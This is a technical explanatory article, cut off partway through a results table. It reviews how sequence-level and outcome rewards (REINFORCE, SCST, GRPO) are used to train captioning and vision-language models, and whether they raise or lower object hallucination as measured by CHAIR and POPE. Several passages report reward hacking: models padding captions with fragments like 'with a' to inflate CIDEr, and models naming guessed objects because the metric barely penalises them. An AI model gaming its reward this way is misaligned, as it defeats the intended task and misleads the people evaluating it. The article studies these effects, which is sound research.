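# Sequence-level and outcome-based rewards for image, video and audio description, and whether they reduce hallucination

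## How these models are trained and how hallucination is counted

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and writes text, and an audio-language model does the same with sound. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and recordings, or describe a scene to someone who cannot see it. Both sometimes write statements that the image, video or audio does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Developers first train these models to predict the next word of a text. Since 2015, many have added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole caption or answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Scores can rise because the model makes fewer unsupported statements, but also because it writes less or adopts wording that the scoring procedure overrates.

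### From pixels and sound to words

Qwen3-VL, a family of openly released models, has a typical design (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each a list of numbers representing one small patch. A smaller network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token", a vector of the same size as those the language model uses for text tokens, which are words or parts of words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence and writes its reply one token at a time. For video, a text timestamp precedes each group of frames.

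Audio models have the same design. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists the parts as an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) puts its encoder and adapter in front of a text model with seven billion parameters. In all these systems, the language model was trained on text alone before it received any image or sound, so it starts with strong associations between things that usually occur together.

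### What next-word training optimises

Training data consist of inputs that already have a text: a photograph with its caption, say, or a recording with a question and an answer. For an input $x$ and a reference text $w_1, \dots, w_T$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. At each position the model receives the input and the reference text so far, and training raises the probability of the word that actually comes next. Qwen3-VL's developers did this first for the merger alone, on about 67 billion tokens, and then for the whole model on more than two trillion. Later fine-tuning on instructions keeps the same loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but applies it only to the response and not to the user's prompt. *UALM* (2025),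 an audio model, likewise computes its loss only on the tokens that the model itself has to produce.

This objective, the token-level likelihood, rewards resemblance to the reference, so it rewards truth only as far as the reference is true and the wording matches. If the reference is "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" and the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.4, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.6 goes to "tan", which is nearly right, or to "white", which is false. Next-word training also teaches the model to guess when a training answer contains detail that the encoder missed. As Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, whoever writes the answers does not know what the model can make out in the picture.

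Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe two mismatches between this objective and how people use the trained model. During training, the model predicts each next word from a correct prefix taken from the reference, but in use it has no reference and must continue from the words it has already written. An early mistake therefore leaves it with a prefix unlike those it was trained on, and further errors can accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues called this exposure bias.

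In image captions, one invented object can lead to another. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, ran the same captioning model twice, the second time blocking every word for an object absent from the image. After the unrestricted version wrote an invented object, its following words differed from the restricted version's 47.3% of the time. An invented cat, for example, could lead to an invented chair. Invented objects also tended to come late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence. Exposure bias would predict this pattern, but so would reliance on habitual word pairs (the word "kitchen" often preceded an invented sink), and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

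The other mismatch is that the loss scores one word at a time, while users and benchmarks evaluate the finished text. Metrics such as CIDEr, which measures weighted word-sequence overlap with several reference captions, depend on counts of matching phrases. These counts do not change smoothly as the model's parameters change, so ordinary gradient training cannot optimize the metrics directly.

### Rewarding a whole output

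A sequence-level reward addresses both mismatches. The model writes a complete output, predicting each word from the words it has already written, and a single score covers the whole output. The score may come from a caption metric, a rule that compares the answer with an answer key, or a judge model (a model that scores outputs). An outcome reward is a sequence-level reward that depends only on the final result. It is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of what the model wrote before the answer.

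Training then needs a way to improve the average reward without differentiating the reward itself. Write $y$ for an output, $r(y)$ for its reward and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes it. The average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

Only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of a function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, and so

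$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, samples an output, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes that output more probable, in proportion to its score.

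In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. If all rewards are positive, every sampled output gets a push upwards, good or bad, and only the difference in the size of the pushes carries information. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. The extra term is $b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$, because probabilities sum to one.

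A toy example shows how a baseline reduces the noise. Suppose a model with one parameter chooses between caption A, with reward 11, and caption B, with reward 10, each with probability one half, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of either +5.5 or −5. The true gradient is their average, +0.25, so half of all samples point the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward makes the estimate $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for A and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ for B, so every sample gives the true gradient. Real cases are never this exact, and a badly chosen baseline can add noise, but a baseline near the typical reward usually helps a great deal. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regressor to predict the typical reward. SCST, the method of Rennie and colleagues, instead uses the reward of the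 model's own greedy caption, which the model writes by taking the most probable word at each step.

Sampling also requires a model that already writes passable text. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a model with random parameters practically never hits on a caption worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from such a start within a reasonable time, so they began with a model that had gone through next-word training. Qwen3-VL keeps that order, with reinforcement learning as the last stage. Many methods also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Sun and colleagues describe it as a guard against reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without doing the intended task better. (A different route, direct preference optimisation or DPO,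 trains on pairs of better and worse outputs and needs no separate reward model.)

### GRPO, and one signal for every word

Most recent work on answering questions about images uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning in text. GRPO takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt. The model writes $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each output gets the advantage

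$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times, twice correctly, for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two correct answers more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and often includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

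Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects that matter for captions. Rewards of 0.81, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 also give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A difference of one hundredth, which could be noise in a judge model, then affects training as much as the difference between right and wrong. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a related "difficulty bias", in which the division gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight for large groups as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. The weight is 2 at a success rate of one half and about 3.3 at one in ten. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found a length bias, because the original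 objective divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. An advantage of −1 comes to −0.02 per token in a bad caption of 50 tokens but only −0.005 in one of 200, so each token in the longer caption is penalized less.

Within one output, though, every word gets the same advantage, because the advantage multiplies the output's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes this for right-or-wrong rewards, where the advantage is constant across all tokens of a response. Suppose the caption is "a cyclist waits at a red light while a dog watches", and the picture has no dog. Training makes both "cyclist" and "dog" more probable if the caption scores above its group's average, and less probable if it scores below. Over many samples some of this cancels out, because captions without the dog should score slightly better, provided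 that the reward detects the dog at all. Even then, that one word has only a small effect on the score compared with everything else that changes it.

The same holds for an outcome reward on a chain of reasoning. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, note that a model can invent what is in a diagram, reach the correct answer by luck or bias, and still receive the full reward, which then applies to the invented content too. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a finer signal, a version of GRPO with "process supervision", in which each intermediate step has its own reward and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps after it. This requires a person or a model to score the steps.

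### Hallucination, omission and wrong answers

Research on text generation distinguishes two types of hallucination. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a statement an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source and an extrinsic one if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, as when a caption gives the correct year a tower opened but nothing in the photograph supports the date. Faithfulness to the source therefore differs from factual accuracy. For captions, the usual concern is faithfulness, or grounding, which is how far the output depends on and is supported by the image, video or audio. Below, "hallucination" covers both types.

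An omission is a salient fact in the input that the output leaves out. It differs from a hallucination and is often more excusable, since a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. A wrong answer is different from both. A model can describe a bar chart perfectly and then add up the bars wrongly, which is an error without a hallucination about the picture. Zhang and colleagues' lucky guesses are the reverse case, where the answer is correct despite a hallucination. A benchmark that records only whether the answer is correct can't be used to distinguish these failures.

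The oldest widely used count of hallucination in captions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

To compute it, a program makes the caption's words singular and uses a list of synonyms to map them to 80 object types ("player" becomes "person"). It then checks each object against the image's ground truth, which combines human object labels with the objects mentioned in human-written reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because annotators label a "dining table" but not every coffee table, and caption writers leave out much of what is in the image. In one of their examples, a model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell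 phone while sitting on a bench. There was no bench, so one of the three object mentions was false and CHAIRi was 0.33. That caption still scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while another model's caption without the bench scored 0.54.

CHAIR covers only those 80 types of object. It does not count wrong colours, numbers, actions or positions, nor does it count omissions. The failure to count omissions matters most for training, as a small example shows. Suppose an image contains six objects: a person, a bench, a bicycle, a dog, an umbrella and a car. Coverage is the share of the six that a caption names.

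| Objects in the caption | Absent objects | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| person, bench, bicycle, backpack | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/6 |
| person, bench | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |
| all six, plus backpack and handbag | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 6/6 |

The second caption has a perfect CHAIRi, though it omits four of the six objects. The first and third captions tie, although the third names twice as many real objects. A model can therefore halve its CHAIRi either by recognizing objects more accurately or by ending its captions earlier, and CHAIRi alone does not show which happened. If a single score counts both real and absent objects, the ranking depends on the penalty for absent ones. When a caption gains one point for each real object and loses one for each absent object, the three captions score 2, 2 and 4, and the long third caption ranks highest. When it loses three points for each absent object, they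 score 0, 2 and 0, and the short second caption ranks highest. Users do not agree on how large the penalty should be. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred coverage and others correctness.

CHAIRs is even more sensitive to length. If each object mention has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with three mentions contains a hallucination 14% of the time and a caption with twelve does so 46% of the time, even though the error rate per mention is the same. Real models show large shifts of this kind. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, for "a short caption" and then "a brief description" of the same images. The average output grew from 64 to 91 words, CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.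 Length does not fully explain the scores, since another model, MiniGPT-4, averaged 116 words under the second prompt with a CHAIRi of only 9.2%. But comparing CHAIR scores before and after training means little unless caption length or coverage is also reported.

### Asking instead of reading

Li and colleagues proposed a test that avoids captions. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" They used 500 images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. They chose the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). The popular and adversarial questions target a weakness that Li and colleagues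 had measured in captions, where about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the dataset. InstructBLIP, the best model in their comparison, scored 89.3 on random questions and 78.5 on adversarial ones. A later, larger version has 27,000 questions drawn from three datasets, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), and researchers still use the test, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

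Those scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" still gets an F1 of 66.7, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. One of the five models in the original study did this on the popular and adversarial questions, and LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time. Reports of POPE scores should therefore include the share of "yes" answers. The tendency to answer "yes" also weakens one argument for the test, that its scores depend little on wording. Li and colleagues report that LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.78 points across four phrasings of the question, against 3.22 for CHAIRi across four caption prompts. But a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will score near 66.7 however the question is phrased.

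Researchers disagree about whether a model's answers to yes-or-no questions reflect what it would write unprompted. Li and colleagues checked two models whose answers were more balanced between yes and no. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had said were absent, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445. Sun and colleagues found that yes-or-no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions, so they built MMHal-Bench with open questions. It has 96 image-question pairs of eight types, including counting, spatial relations, attributes and false premises. One false-premise question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image has no rider.

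MMHal-Bench uses a text-only version of GPT-4 as its judge. GPT-4 rates each response using the question, a list of the object categories in the image and a reference answer written by a person. For two of the models, it agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether a response contained a hallucination. The benchmark can catch errors that CHAIR and POPE cannot, but it has only 96 questions. If a model hallucinates on about half of them, the standard error of that rate is roughly five percentage points. The sample is also skewed, because Sun and colleagues kept the questions on which one particular version of LLaVA hallucinated. The trade-off between inventing and omitting details applies here too. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive responses can score well, and they advise running the benchmark alongside a general test of helpfulness.

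## 2015 to 2022: training on caption metrics raised scores and often hallucination

By 2015, benchmarks ranked captioning models by automatic metrics, which compare a caption with several captions that people wrote for the same image. Reinforcement learning could optimize those metrics, which next-word training did not do. Researchers hoped that training a model on a metric would raise its score and also improve its descriptions. Scores rose quickly and by a lot, but when Rohrbach and colleagues counted invented objects in 2018, they found more of them in several models' captions after this training than before.

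### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues made the first attempt with a method called MIXER. It starts from a model already trained to predict the next word and gradually switches to reinforcement learning, working backwards from the end of the sentence. At first the model receives the reference words for most of the sentence and writes only the last two or three itself. The metric scores the finished sentence, REINFORCE uses that score to train the model on the words it wrote, and the next-word loss still trains it on the rest. After more training the model writes twice as many words, and so on until it writes the whole sentence.

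The reward for captions was BLEU, a metric from machine translation. It measures the share of a caption's word sequences that also occur in a reference, with a penalty for captions that are too short. Ranzato and colleagues used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each, which most later work also uses. MIXER raised BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, from 27.8 to 29.16. A competing method, Data as Demonstrator, also let the model continue from its own words during training but kept the next-word loss, and it reached 28.16. Practice on its own words may therefore account for about a quarter of MIXER's gain, and the reward for the rest. The comparison is rough because Data as Demonstrator has a flaw. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the loss still trains it to write "walk" as the next word.

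The same experiments gave an early sign that gains on one metric might not carry over to another. In text summarization, a model trained on the metric ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for a model trained only to predict the next word.

### How CIDEr scores a caption

Most later work used CIDEr as the reward. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed it to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe an image. They distinguished this from quality, since what people like "often does not correspond to what is human-like".

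To compute CIDEr, a program splits the caption and each reference into n-grams, which are sequences of one to four words. Each n-gram gets a weight, its relative frequency in the sentence multiplied by

$$\log \frac{\text{number of images in the dataset}}{\text{number of images whose references contain the n-gram}}.$$

A word that occurs in the references of every image, as "a" nearly does, has a weight of about zero. A word that occurs for one image in a hundred has a factor of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The weights for n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $g^n$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the caption $c$ and its $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

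$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}.$$

The final score is the mean over the four lengths. The image itself plays no part in the calculation.

COCO's evaluation server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes as more robust to gaming. CIDEr-D limits the credit for repeated words and multiplies each similarity by $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in length between the caption and the reference. It also multiplies the result by 10, and papers often multiply by a further 100, so 0.909 and 90.9 can be the same score.

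This scheme penalizes an invented object only slightly, as a toy calculation shows. The calculation uses a single reference, "a woman talking on a phone sitting on a chair", counts only single words, and gives the five content words equal weight and the small words none.

| Caption | Cosine similarity | Length factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman talking on a phone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
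| a woman sitting and talking on a phone | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| a woman talking on a phone sitting on a bench | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| a woman talking on a phone sitting on a chair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The caption with the wrong seat scores higher than the one that stops at "phone", because "sitting" matches and the length is right. It scores only slightly lower than the caption that mentions sitting without naming a seat. A model that is unsure of the seat therefore gets a higher expected reward by naming one whenever its guess has more than a 23% chance of matching the reference (47% without the length factor). These percentages are only illustrative, since real references vary in length and wording. But COCO told its annotators to write at least eight words, so a cautious short caption will often be shorter than its references.

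Chen and colleagues also scored human captions by collecting one extra caption for each test image and treating it as a model's output. These captions scored only 0.854 on CIDEr-D against five references because people describe the same picture in different words, and models soon exceeded that score.

### Self-critical training

Rennie and colleagues simplified the training in 2016 with SCST and chose CIDEr-D as the reward. In each step, the model writes one sampled and one greedy caption for the same image. The greedy caption is the one it would currently write in use. A program scores both against the image's five reference captions and subtracts the greedy score from the sampled score. The difference multiplies the gradient for every word of the sampled caption. If the sampled caption scores 1.2 and the greedy caption 1.0, all the sampled caption's words become more probable, with a weight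 of 0.2. If the sampled caption scores 0.7, they become less probable, with a weight of 0.3.

On 5,000 COCO test images, a model trained on next-word prediction scored 90.9 on CIDEr. Further training with MIXER, this time with CIDEr as its reward, raised the score to 101.9, while further training with SCST instead raised it to 106.3. Rennie and colleagues found that MIXER's gradual schedule was unnecessary on COCO, and that the greedy baseline scored about four points higher than a learned one. A combination of four SCST models scored 112.3 on the official server, where the previous best was 104.9 and human captions scored 85.4.

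They also trained the same model on each of the other common metrics.

| Training objective | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 90.9 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 52.3 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 31.6 | 55.4 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems, raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by more than ten. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, so Rennie and colleagues concentrated on it. The rise in all four is weaker evidence of better captions than it seems, because every metric compares the caption's words with the same references.

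SCST also produced an early case of reward hacking. In the first experiments, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in CIDEr, despite the safeguards in CIDEr-D. Rennie and colleagues report that they solved the problem completely by treating the end-of-sentence marker as a word. A caption that breaks off after "with a" then contains the sequence "a, end", which hardly any reference contains, so its score drops. They could see the problem because broken sentences are obvious to anyone who reads the captions, whereas an invented object in a fluent sentence is much harder to notice without the picture.

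One of their examples suggests that SCST can make a model more confident without making it right. The photograph shows a boat in an unusual place, against a building. After next-word training, a combination of models without attention (which weights different parts of the image) described parked bicycles, with an average probability of about 37% per word. After SCST, the same kind of model described "a statue of a man on a bike with a building", at about 69% per word. SCST models with attention correctly described a blue boat on the side of a building. This is a single picture, but one would expect greater confidence from SCST because it makes every caption below the greedy score less probable.

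### SPIDEr and human raters

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, doubted the metrics themselves, pointing out that human captions scored lower than the winning systems' captions in the 2015 COCO challenge, although people were still much better at the task. A newer metric, SPICE, did rank human captions first. It parses each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares it with one built from the references, but ignores fluency.

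Training on SPICE alone gave poor results. For a photograph of a fire engine, the model described a double-decker bus and then repeated phrases such as "with a bus on the street" until it reached the length limit. Liu and colleagues noted that a metric can give high scores to captions people consider good and also to captions they consider bad, which is a risk with any reward. This fault may never show when the metric is only used to evaluate finished systems, but training on the metric pushes the model towards any caption that scores highly, including the bad ones.

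Their remedy was SPIDEr, which adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. Researchers later used it for audio captions too. The CIDEr term encourages fluent sentences, and it dominates the sum because CIDEr scores are typically about five times as high as SPICE scores.

Liu and colleagues then had three raters judge each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. With next-word training, 38% of the captions were rated better than "bad". Training on SPIDEr raised that share (p < 0.001), as did training on a mixture of CIDEr, BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE (p = 0.003). SPIDEr beat the mixture by four percentage points (p = 0.014), even though training on the mixture gave higher scores on every metric in it. All the models remained far below human captions, 87% of which were rated better than "bad".

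This is evidence that training on metrics improved captions, but it is weaker evidence about hallucination. Liu and colleagues counted a caption as bad if it missed the main content of the image or if it contained "obviously hallucinated objects/activities/relationships". A model could therefore produce fewer bad captions by omitting less, while inventing as much as before. Small inventions in the background did not make a caption bad, since even a "good" caption could contain minor mistakes.

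### Finer credit and a better baseline

SCST gives every word of a caption the same credit, and several groups tried to assign credit more precisely. Liu and colleagues estimated the value of a word by having the model finish the sentence several times from that point and averaging the scores of the completions. This made training more stable. They needed ten attempts with different settings to get MIXER's best result on their mixture of metrics, while repeated runs of their own method gave similar results. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, credited short stretches of words instead, comparing the expected score after a stretch with the expected score before it. Such methods better identify which words raise the metric, but if "sitting on a bench" raises CIDEr, they reinforce that phrase whether or not the image shows it.

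A simpler change came from Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*. The model samples $K$ captions for an image, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} r_j.$$

Luo sampled five captions per image. Compared with ordinary SCST, CIDEr rose from 126.6 to 129.6 for a Transformer model and from 122.7 to 123.9 for the UpDown model, and the gradient estimates became less noisy. With only one other sample as the baseline, CIDEr was slightly lower than with ordinary SCST.

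This is nearly GRPO's baseline. A little algebra gives $r_k - b_k = \frac{K}{K-1}(r_k - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean of all $K$ rewards, so for five captions the two differ only by a constant factor of 1.25. GRPO adds the division by the standard deviation. By 2020, then, captioning research already had the core of the method that most work on answering questions about images now uses. (Luo in turn traces the baseline to work by Mnih and Rezende in 2016.)

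### Counting invented objects

None of these studies counted hallucinations. Rohrbach and colleagues did in 2018, computing CHAIR for five captioning models after next-word training and again after further training with SCST on CIDEr. LRCN and FC have no attention. Att2In and TopDown can weight different parts of the image for each word, and TopDown-BB does this over regions that an object detector proposes. The figures are CHAIR scores on COCO test images before and after SCST, and lower is better.

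| Model | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |

CIDEr rose for every model, but the number of TopDown captions with an invented object also rose, from about 420 in 5,000 to about 680. After training, TopDown hallucinated almost as often as FC, a much weaker model, although its CIDEr score was 13 points higher. Att2In and TopDown-BB also hallucinated more, LRCN barely changed, and FC hallucinated less. With 5,000 images, chance alone can easily shift such a difference by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, so FC's one-point improvement is weak evidence of a real change. TopDown's increase of about five points is far too large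 to be due to chance.

The result for Att2In depends on how the model generates its captions. The table uses beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial sentences at each step, while greedy decoding keeps only the best one. With greedy decoding, the SCST version of Att2In had a CHAIRs of 10.8, no worse than the next-word version with beam search. The next-word models did worse on CHAIR with narrower beams, so SCST would have come out slightly ahead for Att2In if both versions had used greedy decoding. SCST uses greedy captions as its baseline, so part of the damage to Att2In may come from a mismatch with beam search rather than from the reward.

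Rohrbach and colleagues instead hypothesize that the overall pattern arises because CIDEr does not penalize invented objects enough. Their example of the woman on the phone fits this well, since the caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr and the faithful one 0.54. If the first caption had been SCST's sample and the faithful one the greedy baseline, the difference of +0.33 would have made every word of the sample more probable, including "bench". This training step is hypothetical, because the two captions come from different models, Neural Baby Talk and TopDown. CHAIR counts an object as invented only if no reference mentions it, so the word "bench" cannot have raised the score. The increase must have come from the surrounding words and the greater length, as in the toy calculation above.

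SPIDEr would not have helped here, because the caption with the bench also had the higher SPICE score, 0.22 to 0.13. The faithful caption scored higher on METEOR, but only by 0.26 to 0.23. Subtracting CHAIRs from CIDEr would have reversed the ranking, giving the caption with the bench −0.13 and the faithful one 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues recommend that relevance to the image guide training, though they did not train on CHAIR.

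Adversarial training, another sequence-level objective, reduced hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a captioning model trained this way: a second network learned to tell the model's captions from human ones, while the captioning model learned to make this harder. CHAIRs fell from 10.7 to 8.2, and CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3. In earlier human evaluations that they cite, the captions were rated about as good as those of the ordinary version. They suggest that hallucination fell because people rarely mention absent objects, so an invented object helps the second network identify a machine caption. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the increase in hallucination came from rewarding CIDEr rather than from scoring whole captions.

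### Where the invented objects came from

To find out why captioning models invent objects, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the models' errors with the predictions of two simpler models. An image classifier estimated how likely each object was from the picture alone, and a language model predicted the next word from the preceding words without the picture. In one example, a captioning model described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, carrots and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". The error therefore seems to come from learned word patterns rather than a failure to recognize something in the picture.

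They removed components from TopDown one after another and applied this comparison to each version. The full version had a CHAIRs of 10.8. Removing attention raised it to 14.2, and also removing the spatial map of image features raised it to 25.7. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors resembled the language model's guesses rather than the image classifier's. The FC model's errors resembled the language model's early in training and the classifier's later, so models seem to learn fluent language before they learn to connect it with the image.

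CIDEr training may have strengthened these habits, but the experiment did not test this, because it compared architectures and stages of training, not versions with and without SCST. The link is plausible because CIDEr rewards phrases that many people use, and nearly all the models hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object, often after "sitting" or "top".

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested whether adding CHAIR to the usual metrics makes them better predictors of people's preferences. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated captions from five models for 500 images from 1 to 5, with three ratings per image. For each image, the researchers correlated the five captions' average ratings with their CIDEr scores, and the mean correlation was 0.282. Adding 1 − CHAIRs to CIDEr raised it to 0.321, and the gains for METEOR and SPICE were similar. People evidently dislike invented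 objects more than the metrics reflect, but even the combined score explains only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. One of the five models was TopDown after SCST, but the published results don't include average ratings for each model, so they don't show whether people liked its captions less than those of ordinary TopDown.

### Replication and larger models

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) repeated the comparison in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, using their own training runs and no beam search, which removes the complication in the Att2In result. For UpDown, which Rohrbach and colleagues call TopDown-BB, CIDEr rose from 108.4 to 121.5 and CHAIRs from 10.1 to 11.9. For AoA, a newer model, CIDEr rose from 111.0 to 127.2 and CHAIRs from 9.1 to 9.6, while CHAIRi fell from 6.2 to 6.1. UpDown's increase in hallucination therefore does not depend on beam search, but it is smaller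 than TopDown's in 2018, and AoA had hardly any increase.

Biten and colleagues concluded that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more, but one of their own results goes against this. They gave UpDown a list of the objects in the image as an extra input, with true labels in training and an object detector's labels in testing. With next-word training, this version had a CHAIRs of 6.4, and SCST lowered it to 5.9 while raising CIDEr from 112.7 to 124.7. When the true labels were supplied in testing too, SCST lowered CHAIRs from 4.5 to 3.5. So CIDEr training need not increase hallucination if the model has reliable information about which objects are present. Perhaps the model then guesses less, and the objects it names are more likely to be ones that the references mention. With AoA and detected labels, however, SCST raised CHAIRs from 7.1 to 7.8.

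The models of 2018 were small, and larger ones trained on millions of images might not share their faults. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, using publicly released models pretrained on 6.5 million to 129 million image-text pairs and then trained on COCO captions. They compared four of the models with and without SCST. They also tested two of the four on "out-of-domain" images from NoCaps, a collection with many kinds of objects that COCO's captions do not cover.

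| Model and test images | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base, COCO | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 | 7.1 → 7.2 |
| VinVL Base, COCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 | 5.3 → 5.7 |
| VinVL Large, COCO | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5 → 10.6 | 5.5 → 5.6 |
| OFA Large, COCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 | 4.7 → 4.2 |
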